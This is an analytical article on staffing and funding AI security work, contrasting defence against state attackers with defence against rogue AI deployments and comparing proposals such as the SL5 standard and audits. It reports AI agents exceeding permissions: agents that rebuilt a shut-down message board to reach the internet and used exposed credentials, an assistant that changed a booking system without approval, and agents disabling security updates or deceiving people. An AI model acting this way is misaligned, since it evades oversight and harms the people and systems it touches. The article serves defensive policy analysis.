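She also thinks that people outside the AI safety community are "highly unlikely" to take up these problems. If she is right, a job on rogue deployments may go undone if an engineer turns it down, whereas a chipmaker or a government would eventually fill many of the jobs in defence against spies. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the general point that if nobody does a piece of research now, people usually do it later. In those cases, the benefit of doing it now is that progress comes sooner.

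### Have outsiders started?

Chaver's prediction already looked weaker before the summer of 2026. On 1 May, ten weeks before the Hugging Face attack, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI agents. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* covers both threats to agents and risks from the agents' own behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives behaviour risks their own heading, alongside excessive privileges and poor configuration.

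In one example from the Five Eyes guidance on agentic AI, an organisation tells an agent to keep a system running as much as possible, and the agent switches off security updates to avoid restarts. The guidance also warns that agents can deceive people, according to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*. The NSA, an intelligence service that focuses on foreign states, helped write this warning about AI systems with no human attacker behind them.

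On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the warning to a real case. Without the user's approval, an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The harm was trivial, but the agency treated the case as an example of goal misalignment.

Less than a week earlier, the Hugging Face attack had brought the subject to Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. In a last-minute session, two OpenAI researchers described how the agents had built a message board inside the company's software package manager. OpenAI shut the board down in early July, but the agents rebuilt it four days later and used it to work out how to reach the internet, according to SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026).

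The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concluded that conventional controls remain necessary but are not enough against such agents. Gadi Evron, who advises it on AI, said companies must track agents' actions and decisions from the inside instead of relying on sandboxes and outside monitoring (both in ITWeb's *‘Agents find a way’ as AI attacks evolve*). The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which ranks the risks of AI applications, moved agents with more access than they need up three places to third in its 2026 list, according to ITWeb's *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*.

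Much of the industry drew a different lesson, treating the attack by runaway AI mostly as a preview of attacks by people. At Black Hat, OpenAI's Michael Dalton told the audience to expect attackers to deliberately build and use teams of offensive agents. Lior Div, who runs the start-up 7AI, wanted less hype about the incident and more discussion of solutions, according to Insider.gr's *Η επίθεση στη Hugging Face σηματοδοτεί την έναρξη μιας επικίνδυνης εποχής κυβερνοεπιθέσεων*. Most of the security professionals quoted in such coverage work for companies that sell protection.

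Outsiders have started working on agents that exceed their permissions in ordinary businesses. Chaver's category is narrower and mostly concerns what happens inside the companies that train frontier models. A bank's security team has no access to those companies' machines and little reason to study a model that hides its behaviour from its own developer. The incidents have therefore weakened her prediction but not refuted it, and the staff most likely to fill the gap already work at frontier AI companies.

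### Defences against both

An engineer may not have to choose between countering state attackers and reducing catastrophic risk, because some defences hinder both spies and rogue AI. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, recommends securing AI agents with restricted access to sensitive data and critical systems, strong identity checks, several layers of defence and continuous monitoring. A company worried about foreign intelligence officers would use much the same measures.

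Richard Ford of the security company Integrity360 told ITWeb that the agents in the Hugging Face attack reached the internet through a package service in their own sandbox, then used 14 Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed online. He recommends blocking outgoing traffic at the network level and issuing credentials that expire within hours. Either measure would also have hindered a human intruder in the same sandbox.

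Chaver writes that the problems share many techniques, so someone whose first choice proves hopeless should be able to switch fairly easily. A first job defending against spies is therefore less of a commitment than it may seem.

Defences against human attackers and against AI agents overlap only in part. Passwords and locked doors keep strangers out, but as Khetan Gajjar of the security company Mimecast told ITWeb, an AI agent is already inside, with valid credentials and a mandate to act by itself. Developers can also watch an agent far more closely than they can watch an employee. Investigators recovered transcripts in which the Hugging Face agents recognised that their actions were out of scope and continued anyway. No company can read a spy's reasoning this way, so a specialist in monitoring AI reasoning adds little to the defence against human spies.

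Limits on outgoing data also don't prevent sabotage, because sabotage doesn't require moving terabytes out of a data centre. A state that wants a model to misbehave could corrupt a small part of the data used to train a monitoring system, and a misaligned model might then misbehave undetected. This is hard to prevent because training requires a continuing flow of incoming data.

Protecting a model from spies sometimes hinders work on catastrophic risk. Much of the research on controlling AI consists of testing the most powerful model available to see how it misbehaves, which requires many people to have access to it. If a company restricts access to keep spies out, fewer researchers can find out whether the model is dangerous.

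### What one more worker adds

The neglectedness argument says that an extra person does more good where few people work, because the first ones take the easiest and most valuable tasks. Cotton-Barratt makes this precise with what he calls a law of logarithmic returns. In a field with many separate problems, the total benefit tends to grow with the logarithm of the effort:

Benefit = w × ln(n) + a constant

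If a problem has weight w and n workers, one more worker adds w × (ln(n + 1) − ln(n)), which is close to w ÷ n. A problem with ten times as many workers as another must therefore have about ten times the weight for the next worker to add as much there.

The weight measures how much good a given percentage increase in workers would do. It therefore depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe is, and on how far work can reduce the danger. Someone who thinks theft by a state would be terrible but impossible to prevent should give it a low weight.

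Chaver's estimates have midpoints of 106 people on human attackers and 13 on rogue AI. Call the two weights H and R. The next worker does equal good on either problem when

H ÷ 106 = R ÷ 13, so H ÷ R = 106 ÷ 13, or about 8.2.

On these figures, the next security worker should work on human attackers only if those attackers matter about eight times as much as rogue AI. Human attackers here include terrorists and criminals as well as states, because Chaver counted them together.

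Now suppose that 30% of the work on human attackers also protects against rogue AI. The effective workforce on rogue AI is then 13 + 0.3 × 106 = 44.8, so one more person there adds R ÷ 44.8. One more person on human attackers adds H ÷ 106, plus 0.3 × R ÷ 44.8 through the overlap. The two are equal when

H ÷ 106 = 0.7 × R ÷ 44.8, so H ÷ R = 0.7 × 106 ÷ 44.8, or about 1.7.

An engineer who considers human attackers three times as important as rogue AI should work on rogue AI if the defences have nothing in common, but on human attackers if 30% of the benefit of that work also applies to rogue AI. At 30% overlap, the two choices are equally good when human attackers are about 1.7 times as important. This break-even falls to 1 at about 44% overlap. If work on rogue AI also gave 30% of its benefit against human attackers, the break-even would be about 2.5 instead of 1.7. Nobody has measured the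 overlap, and the 30% is only an illustration.

The headcounts are also uncertain, mainly because Chaver's count leaves out most security staff at frontier AI companies. The next table shows several alternatives. The figure of 300 extra staff would be about right if four companies each had a security team of 72, the size Anthropic's team might have reached after its planned doubling.

| Assumption | People on human attackers | People on rogue AI | Break-even without overlap | Break-even with 30% overlap |
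|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaver's midpoints | 106 | 13 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| The most even split in her ranges | 82 | 20 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| The least even split in her ranges | 130 | 6 | 21.7 | 2.0 |
| 300 uncounted company staff on human attackers | 406 | 13 | 31.2 | 2.1 |
| The same, and 50 uncounted staff on rogue AI | 406 | 63 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| 93 newcomers to rogue AI | 106 | 106 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Including the uncounted staff nearly quadruples the break-even if there is no overlap, but hardly changes it if there is, because they then also add to the effective workforce on rogue AI. A 30% overlap would keep the break-even below 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, however many people worked on human attackers. But staff who mostly manage laptops and passwords may contribute much less than 30%, which would make the true break-even higher.

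The last row shows how quickly a problem can stop being neglected. If 93 people moved to work on rogue AI, the two workforces would be the same size. OpenAI's security sprint alone involved more than 250 people, though few of them worked on rogue AI.

The logarithm is also an assumption. Cotton-Barratt writes that it does not hold at the very beginning of a field, where returns may be higher, and cites a study that found a square-root curve in young scientific fields. With a square root, the break-even without overlap falls from 8.2 to 2.9. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Open Philanthropy used logarithmic returns by default but once applied a flatter curve, with an exponent of 0.375, to GiveWell's recommended charities. With that curve, the break-even would be 2.2 without overlap and about 1 with it. Rogue AI is a young field, so 8.2 may well overstate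 the advantage of joining it.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns don't guarantee more impact in neglected areas, and may be less common than people assume. For example, a monitoring team might need ten people to cover a data centre day and night, so the first nine would achieve little until the tenth joined.

The engineer's own abilities can outweigh all of this. If she has spent her career designing secure chips and would be three times as productive against human attackers, her break-even falls from 8.2 to 2.7. Chaver similarly hopes that people with hardware experience will work on data centre hardware instead of new monitoring software.

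### Objections to more security of either kind

Some critics would assign the next security worker to neither problem. Chaver mentions the argument that a superintelligent AI would get past any security people could devise, so only alignment matters. Even the Hugging Face agents, which were far from superintelligent, rebuilt their message board within days of losing it. But AI systems will probably go through a period when they are dangerous and people can still stop them. Good security during that period could catch a failed escape attempt, and the evidence might persuade governments to act. The objection is a stronger reason to avoid relying on containment forever than to neglect it now.

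Another worry is that security concentrates power, because a company that keeps its weights private also decides who may use the model. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that many leaders of frontier AI companies are thoughtful people, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". The Cloud Security Alliance found the same problem in practice after the Hugging Face attack. Safeguards that stop a model from helping attackers can also stop it from helping defenders during an incident, so the alliance advises organisations to keep a tested, openly published model ready.

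Brundage does not want every model closely guarded, and a company can protect its weights while letting many people use the model through an online service. But the company still chooses its customers. Security that also constrains the company's own leaders, such as a rule that several people must approve any copying of the weights, would address more of Konwinski's concern than security aimed only at outsiders.

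Chaver also mentions that stronger security could provoke a pre-emptive strike, though she doesn't develop the point. A government that can neither steal its rival's model nor find out how powerful it is may assume the worst and attack a data centre before it is too late. Letting rivals test a model without copying it could reduce that fear, if they could be sure it was the most powerful one. Chaver counts 20 to 30 people working on verification, which addresses part of this problem. Adding security workers without also adding people to work on verification could make a strike more likely.

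Treating AI as a national security asset may encourage governments to rush. Officials who see a model as a source of power over other countries have reasons to deploy it sooner, centralise access to it and tolerate more risk. In the 1990s, some governments opposed strong encryption because it interfered with surveillance, and proposed backdoors that criminals could also have exploited.

National security professionals do not all favour speed, however. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey report by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 72% of respondents put misuse of AI by adversaries among the top three threats to the United States. Yet most also thought the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. They responded between 30 April and 15 July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed its part in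 the Hugging Face attack. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey.

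## Proposals for moving people and money

Funders, career advisers, policy institutes and security companies have proposed ways to create more AI security jobs and find people to fill them. Some proposals rely on volunteers, while others would spend public money or change AI companies' incentives to improve security.

### Redirecting specialists

Chaver calls her five priority problems the AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist. Three of them mainly concern human attackers, including states, and two concern rogue AI. She expects work on each problem to pass through three stages:

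1. A policy research organisation defines the goal and suggests solutions.
2. A technical organisation turns a suggestion into something that works.
3. Companies adopt it because a start-up sells it to them, an industry standard includes it or a regulator requires it.

Few organisations outside the frontier AI companies carry out the second stage, and she suggests three kinds that could. A non-profit could develop security technology and publish it for anyone to use. A consultancy such as Amodo Design could build a prototype to a specification, which might persuade officials that an idea works or give a larger manufacturer something to develop. A start-up could build a product and sell it. The founders of all three need to know how frontier AI companies operate, or their technology will be hard to adopt. They also need staff who can attack that technology as skilfully as a state would.

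The people Chaver finds scarcest are:

- mid-career security engineers from frontier AI companies, large cloud providers or national security
- engineers who know the hardware and systems on which AI models run
- people who can write standards or win over companies and lawmakers
- founders and leaders for new projects.

Lawyers and former officials could do some of the writing and persuading, so the programme doesn't depend only on engineers. But it risks drawing engineers away from the frontier AI companies' own security teams, and a start-up that hires one of them may add little to the total security effort.

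Chaver argues that security has practical advantages over other AI safety work. Its problems are well defined, many of the techniques already exist, and most of the defences would still be useful if future AI systems worked quite differently from today's. She concedes that security could prove too expensive or too easy to defeat by persuading people, and that some other safety fields may be smaller and just as important.

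The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours makes a similar appeal to individuals. Its *AI security* recommends the career mainly to people who already have security experience, because they can learn the AI they need much faster than an AI researcher can learn security. It advises them to start applying for jobs immediately. Demand is greatest in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and the field has far more junior people than senior people to direct them.

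80,000 Hours warns that a newcomer may have no colleagues with security experience and little supervision, and may build something that hardly anyone uses. It also warns that many jobs with "AI security" in the title are ordinary cybersecurity jobs that use AI tools, so a reader who takes the first offer may not reduce catastrophic risk. Its guide covers outside attackers, misaligned AI and treaty verification, and leaves readers to choose among them.

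Chaver and 80,000 Hours send experienced people to Heron, which gives career advice to security specialists and runs a research fellowship. Neither reports how many people have changed jobs after reading the advice or speaking to an adviser. Even a large number would be hard to interpret, since someone who books a call about AI security might have changed jobs anyway.

### Recruiting from the wider profession

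The former Australian intelligence employee who sells AI security courses to companies has tried to explain why so few cybersecurity workers work on catastrophic risk. These workers distrust new claims about AI because vendors have been selling them "revolutionary" AI products for more than a decade, and many of those products did little. They also get their information from security blogs, video channels and conferences such as BSides, where few people discuss the loss of human control over AI. Those who become interested mostly find jobs protecting a company's chatbot or its compliance record.

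The founder recommends material written for security professionals in their own vocabulary, published where they already look. Free training, such as the week-long introductory AI Security Bootcamp, would help people whose employers won't pay for a course or give them time off. Conferences such as the AI Security Forum let specialists meet potential employers. At the 2023 forum, the founder saw more than a handful of AI security professionals in one room for the first time.

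Spending on regulatory compliance could help train people to work on catastrophic risk. If a regulator requires a bank to assess its AI systems, the bank needs a training budget, its staff learn how attackers manipulate models, and some of them may later apply that knowledge to larger dangers. The last step is doubtful, because people whose employer trained them for compliance work have an obvious reason to stay in it.

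No published evidence from these schemes shows how many graduates change jobs. Until graduates do, their training mostly protects against privacy breaches and criminals. A small success rate could still matter because the target fields are so small. If 500 people took a course and 2% moved to work on rogue AI, the ten newcomers would nearly double that workforce, which is 13 at the midpoint of Chaver's estimates. The 2% is illustrative, but a course provider could find the real figure by contacting graduates a year later and comparing them with applicants who did not get a place.

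### Building defences ahead of demand

The SL5 Task Force is trying to design defences against the strongest states before AI companies ask for them. In May 2025 its co-leader described a group of about 40 people from across the industry (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). More than 100 specialists from frontier AI companies, the US intelligence community and elsewhere have since taken part, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page for applicants to a research fellowship. Most presumably have other jobs, since the Institute for Security and Technology, where the project began, listed a team of only six. Thiergart has since founded a separate organisation, Security Level 5, which 80,000 Hours groups with for-profit companies and start-ups.

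The project aims to give companies the option of switching to SL5. Once the designs are ready, a company should be able to switch within three to six months of deciding to, but the plan doesn't require any company to switch.

Thiergart and colleagues call their standard version 0.1 and expect to revise it substantially. They wrote it as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US standards agency. An overlay selects measures from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular use, so security staff who already work with the catalogue will recognise the format. Some requirements imitate abilities that only governments have, and the standard marks where a government may eventually have to help.

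The standard is meant to protect a company's most capable models, its research and software, the data that goes into the models and the answers that come out. Each company sets its own capability threshold above which a model needs SL5, so a company that set the threshold too high could follow the standard without covering a dangerous model.

The team next plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier AI companies within the year. One task is to measure how much an air gap, the complete separation of a network from the outside world, slows researchers down. A good measurement would be useful whatever the result, because companies that resist isolation or doubt its feasibility have had little evidence beyond their own estimates.

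#### Can the team meet its 2028 target?

The team wants frontier AI companies to be able to withstand states' top operations by 2028. Gekker and colleagues estimate that SL5 will take at least five years and active support from national security agencies. That means mid-2031 at the earliest, counting from the publication of their agenda, and still no earlier than 2030 counting from Thiergart's talk.

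The two forecasts partly concern different things, since a tested design that a company could adopt is an easier goal than a working company protected to SL5. But if the designs were ready in 2028 and a company could switch within six months, it would reach SL5 well before 2031, so the forecasts still disagree. Thiergart herself thought in 2025 that the effort was probably about three years late. She argued that it would make attacks much more expensive even if it fell short.

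#### How far the standard limits the AI inside

The standard treats misaligned or compromised AI models as a distinct kind of insider threat that may sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of one of its grantees, likewise gives two reasons for the work. Protecting models from state attackers would keep unsafe ones from spreading, and containing the models would give researchers more time to solve alignment.

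An air gap helps against both state attackers and catastrophic risk, because a spy abroad cannot connect to the machines and a model cannot send its weights out over a network with no outside connection. An air gap would also have closed the route that OpenAI's agents took to the internet in July 2026. Simpler systems, which Thiergart considers essential to SL5, would leave both human hackers and AI systems with fewer flaws to exploit.

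Walls, guards and checks on suppliers do much less against a model that the company installed in the building. An air gap also doesn't stop a model from writing a hidden flaw into its successor if both run behind it. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed the behaviour of AI insiders and the design of systems to contain and monitor them as open research problems. She also said that no specification could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely.

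The fellowship page gives a rough idea of where the team's effort goes. Of the nine areas of work it lists, only research on vulnerabilities and threats specific to AI clearly addresses dangers that ordinary high-security sites do not face. The others include physical security, supply chains, custom hardware and standards. Anyone who joins will therefore probably spend most of their time defending against state attackers, though some of that work will also help restrain the model.

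#### Hardware and a national sprint

Gekker and colleagues propose a more specialised defence called a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing needed to run the model. Outside software could send in a question and receive an answer, but there would be no command for reading the weights. Inside the chip, the weights would sit in memory that can be written only once and has no path into the area that holds questions and answers.

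Confidential computing, today's alternative, depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights. A single device with few functions would be easier to check. The device would also make it very hard for a model to steal its own weights, though it would not stop the model from giving harmful answers or sabotaging code.

A thief might reconstruct a model from a very large number of its answers, so the module would have to limit how much each answer reveals. A module built only for running models would also leave the weights exposed during training. Gekker and colleagues suggest keeping the loss of speed below 10%, and they think the complete module is several years away. Leading firms estimate that protection from physical tampering by states would take 18 months to four years to develop.

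The largest version of this approach would be a national programme. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes one that would work on hardware, software, personnel and buildings together. He too describes the result as an option, which the US government and industry could use if protection from the most capable states becomes strategically important.

### Using government

Governments have defences that no company can buy, including secure sites, counter-intelligence services and professional teams that break into foreign networks. Gekker and colleagues want to use these defences through partnerships between governments and companies. They estimate that companies can reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 needs public help.

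In a partnership, the Department of Energy might let an AI company train models at a site that already protects nuclear secrets. A government team might attack the company's network to show what a state could do. The government could also pay part of the cost, or promise to buy services from companies that reach a certain security level. The department's existing partnerships with AI companies have mostly been for scientific research, but the same buildings could be used for security.

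These arrangements are mainly for defending against states. A secure site would also restrict a rogue AI system, but hardly anyone would build one for that reason. The main difficulty is keeping the arrangements going long enough. Comparable partnerships in other fields often run for more than 20 years, but a new administration or a budget cut can end one much sooner. The partners would also have to agree on who sets the standards and who checks the work.

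#### Deterrence

A deterrence strategy would need policy researchers and officials more than engineers. Gekker and colleagues imagine a detailed, mostly secret document that tells US agencies how to respond to the theft or sabotage of AI systems, and a shorter public statement that warns other governments. Think tanks could prepare by working out proportionate responses and listing the legal powers the government already has. No office is currently responsible for the job.

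Deterrence requires no new technology and could begin before the first major theft. But a public warning might reveal to rivals which targets are valuable and poorly defended, and too harsh a response could escalate a conflict. Deterrence would also do nothing about a rogue deployment with no state behind it, since sanctions don't deter a model.

#### Vetting staff

Ordinary background checks cover criminal records and past jobs. Government clearance investigators also look at debts, foreign contacts and other signs that someone could blackmail or recruit an employee. Gekker and colleagues suggest either extending clearances to AI researchers in sensitive posts or running only the most relevant checks without a formal clearance. They cite the Google engineer convicted of stealing for China and North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs in the United States.

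Vetting would reduce insider threats from people, including spies. It has no equivalent for AI systems, because it looks for things like debts and relatives abroad, which they don't have. Thiergart considers the US clearance process too slow for the industry and wants new criteria that would let trustworthy foreign staff keep working. A cheaper check with fewer questions would fit her aims better than a full clearance, but it would also miss more threats.

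Gekker and colleagues point to a possible legal route in Section 1627 of the US defence authorisation for 2026, a proposal on security requirements for AI companies that contract with the defence department. They say lawmakers still had to work out how to determine which companies it covered, enforce it and protect trade secrets.

#### Sharing information about incidents

Companies in finance, energy and health care already run centres where members warn each other about attacks. Gekker and colleagues recommend a similar centre for AI. Members would report break-ins, near misses and failures particular to AI, and government agencies would pass on intelligence about foreign hackers. Members could remove confidential details from their reports, and the centre would send urgent warnings without waiting for a complete account.

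This would help against state attackers and rogue AI at the same cost, if members report their own models' behaviour as readily as they report intruders. They may be reluctant to, because a company that admits its agents attacked someone faces lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, while a company that reports a foreign spy is a victim. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest legal protection for reports made in good faith. Competition law may also limit what rivals can tell each other, and the centre's records would be a target for theft.

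The Frontier Model Forum already coordinates some of the largest companies, so a new centre could build on that work. Gekker and colleagues call the centres in other industries effective, but they don't estimate how many attacks one would prevent in AI.

#### Calling experts into government in a crisis

LawAI thinks the United States could, within two to five years, face a crisis in which AI plays a decisive part. Its seven scenarios include a hostile group using a frontier model in a cyberattack and an autonomous agent spreading across networks, so its plan covers state attackers, criminals and rogue AI. In such a crisis, the government would need outside experts within days or weeks, but even its faster hiring routes take three to six months.

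Each route also has a legal drawback:

| Route | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Government and the expert's employer can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, including frontier AI companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from private companies | The expert may not do work that regular employees do |
| Schedule A appointment | Fewer limits on the work | No cost-sharing, so pay may be far below the expert's usual salary |

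Clearances add to the delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and Top Secret access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. Many experts also own shares in AI companies, which creates a conflict of interest. Few would sell their shares for a job that lasts a few weeks.

LawAI's main proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would choose experts and give them security clearances in advance, train them together and call them up when needed, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. Smaller steps include listing the specialists that agencies already employ, keeping contractors on call, speeding up clearances and hiring recruiters who understand AI. LawAI thinks none of these smaller steps would be enough alone.

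A reserve corps would move people only during an emergency, so it would add nobody to the daily work of preventing theft or rogue deployments. LawAI leaves that work for further research. The corps could also take engineers from an AI company while that company is under attack and needs them. It is designed to respond quickly, but nobody has tried it yet.

#### What governments have adopted

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes the catalogue behind the SL5 standard, released a concept paper on its own overlays for AI systems in August 2025. By early 2026 it was seeking comments, due on 13 February, on an outline that covered the fine-tuning of predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. That outline is still some distance from covering how to protect a frontier model from a foreign intelligence service.

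NIST describes the overlays as a voluntary starting point, but the shared format could make it easier for officials to adopt parts of the SL5 standard later. According to MATS, the SL5 team's plans include working with NIST and AI companies on voluntary industry standards.

### Changing company incentives

The proposals so far would mostly make security easier for companies that want it. Audits, liability and conditions on training would give reluctant companies a reason to spend more.

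#### Outside audits

Gekker and colleagues propose audits that check whether a company's defences work as its policy claims. Auditors would test the real systems as well as the paperwork, and government teams that know what foreign states can do would plan some of the attacks. In another version, attackers and defenders work side by side, so the company can fix each weakness as soon as someone finds it.

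Two of the proposals come from other industries. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every working reactor. And since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American law has barred auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audit, which removes one motive for a favourable report. Applied to AI, the second rule would affect Irregular, which sells AI companies both audits and other security services.

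Resident inspectors would take a noticeable share of the available specialists. Placing two at each of the 12 companies that had published safety policies by the end of 2025 would take 24 people, slightly more than the entire staff of CAISI by LawAI's estimate. Inspectors could already check who has access to a model's weights, but nobody has a reliable way to check that the model will behave as its developer claims. They would therefore learn more from early audits about defences against states than about rogue AI.

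Companies may also learn to pass the test without becoming safer. Gekker and colleagues want researchers to find out whether different auditors reach the same verdict, and whether companies with good results later have fewer incidents. Nobody has yet measured either for AI security.

#### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm that its poor security causes. Gekker and colleagues mention it briefly, as a way to reward good practice. Lawmakers could offer a safe harbour, meaning protection from some legal claims, to companies that pass an outside security check.

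Suppose a company expects breaches to cost it $50 million a year in legal claims, and a safe harbour would remove 80% of that. Qualifying would save the company $40 million a year, so it would pay for a standard that cost $30 million a year, but not for SL5 at $3 billion.

The threat of a lawsuit works only if a victim can find out what happened and prove it, which is usually easier after a rogue deployment than after a theft by a state. Liability would therefore probably push companies harder toward controlling their own models than toward stopping spies. None of the proposals includes measurements of its effect on AI companies' security spending or staffing.

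#### Security conditions on models and training

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for starting with the models that companies use internally. Some of these have no safeguards because researchers need to test what the models can do. Others are deliberately given dangerous habits so that researchers can study them, and some have access to the systems that train new models. Each company would list all its internal models and apply stronger security to those that pose more risk than its best public model. At a minimum, that security would protect against the leading state-sponsored groups described in RAND's SL4.

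The proposal covers both spies and models that act as insiders. Companies would have to consider what a thief could do with each model and what the model could do with its own access. If they used AI to sort the models, they would need to guard against one system deliberately hiding another's risks. The stronger rules would at first apply to only a few models, so a company could learn what the rules cost before extending them.

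Recent mistakes at Anthropic show why internal models deserve attention. On the day in April 2026 when the company began a limited release of its Mythos Preview model, unauthorised users reached it through a contractor's access, without needing an advanced attack. The proposal's weakness is that companies would write the rules into their own policies and could later remove them, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

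OpenAI has come closest to testing a condition on training, by imposing security requirements on training runs in August 2026. The requirements are good evidence that such a condition can move labour quickly, but weaker evidence about its effect on security. A model in training got onto the internet the following month, and nobody knows what would have happened without the requirements.

A government could apply the same idea to every company. Gekker and colleagues suggest allowing a model's release only if its developer meets a set security level, so that careful companies don't lose to careless ones. Thiergart prefers to reward companies that reach SL4 or SL5, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. Data centres need a lot of power and take years to build, so these rewards might be worth more to a company than a modest grant.

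The US government can already act fast. According to 80,000 Hours, officials citing national security forced Anthropic to disable a public version of Mythos within days of its release. The order concerned who could use the model, but did not require better protection for the weights or control of the model inside the company.

Companies and their backers could also pay for research without any new rules. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of OpenAI, has committed an initial $25 billion to philanthropy. One-thousandth of that, $25 million, is within the estimated range for a year's pay for everyone Chaver counted as working on the priority problems. The foundation has a programme on resilience to AI, but catastrophic risk does not appear to be its main focus so far.

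### How the proposals compare

The entries for speed and cost are rough judgements where the people behind a proposal give no figure.

| Proposal | Main threat | Speed | Cost | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist, career guides and advising | Human attackers and rogue AI | Months | Low | No published count of job changes |
| Free training and compliance-led courses | Commercial threats, unless graduates move | A week or more to train; unknown time to move | Low | One founder's account of changed opinions; no job data |
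| SL5 standard and prototype | States, and models copying themselves out | 2028 target; at least five years on another estimate | Low to design, very high to adopt | First version of the standard; no measured protection |
| Secure weight module | States and other thieves | Several years | High | None, since nobody has built the device |
| Public-private investment | States | At least five years for SL5 | High | Precedents in other fields only |
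| Deterrence strategy | States | A year or more | Low, unless a conflict escalates | Not measured for AI |
| Staff vetting | Human insiders, including spies | Months per person | Moderate | Not measured for AI companies |
| Incident sharing | States, criminals and rogue AI | About a year, if companies agree | Low to moderate | Precedents in other industries only |
| Reserve corps | Any AI crisis | Years to set up, then days or weeks | Moderate | None, since nobody has tried it |
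| Outside audits | States now, rogue AI as tools improve | A year or more | Moderate | Not measured for AI security |
| Liability and safe harbour | Harm that victims can trace | Years | Low for governments | Not measured for AI security |
| Security conditions on training | States and rogue AI | Weeks inside a company, longer by law | Lost research time | Changed work at OpenAI; a further failure followed |

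Many of these proposals need the same people. An engineer who has protected a frontier model could help write the SL5 standard, audit a competitor, join the reserve corps or found a start-up, but could not do all of these well in the same year. If governments and donors funded all the proposals at once, they would first bid up salaries. Training more people could eventually ease the shortage. Work on deterrence and liability can start sooner because it depends mainly on lawyers and policy specialists.

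The cheapest proposals would also cost the least to evaluate. Heron or a training provider could ask participants, before they start and again a year later, where they work and how much of their time goes to state attackers, rogue AI or neither. Comparing their answers with those of similar applicants the scheme rejected would show roughly how many people it had moved. A survey of a few hundred people would cost a small fraction of one senior engineer's salary.
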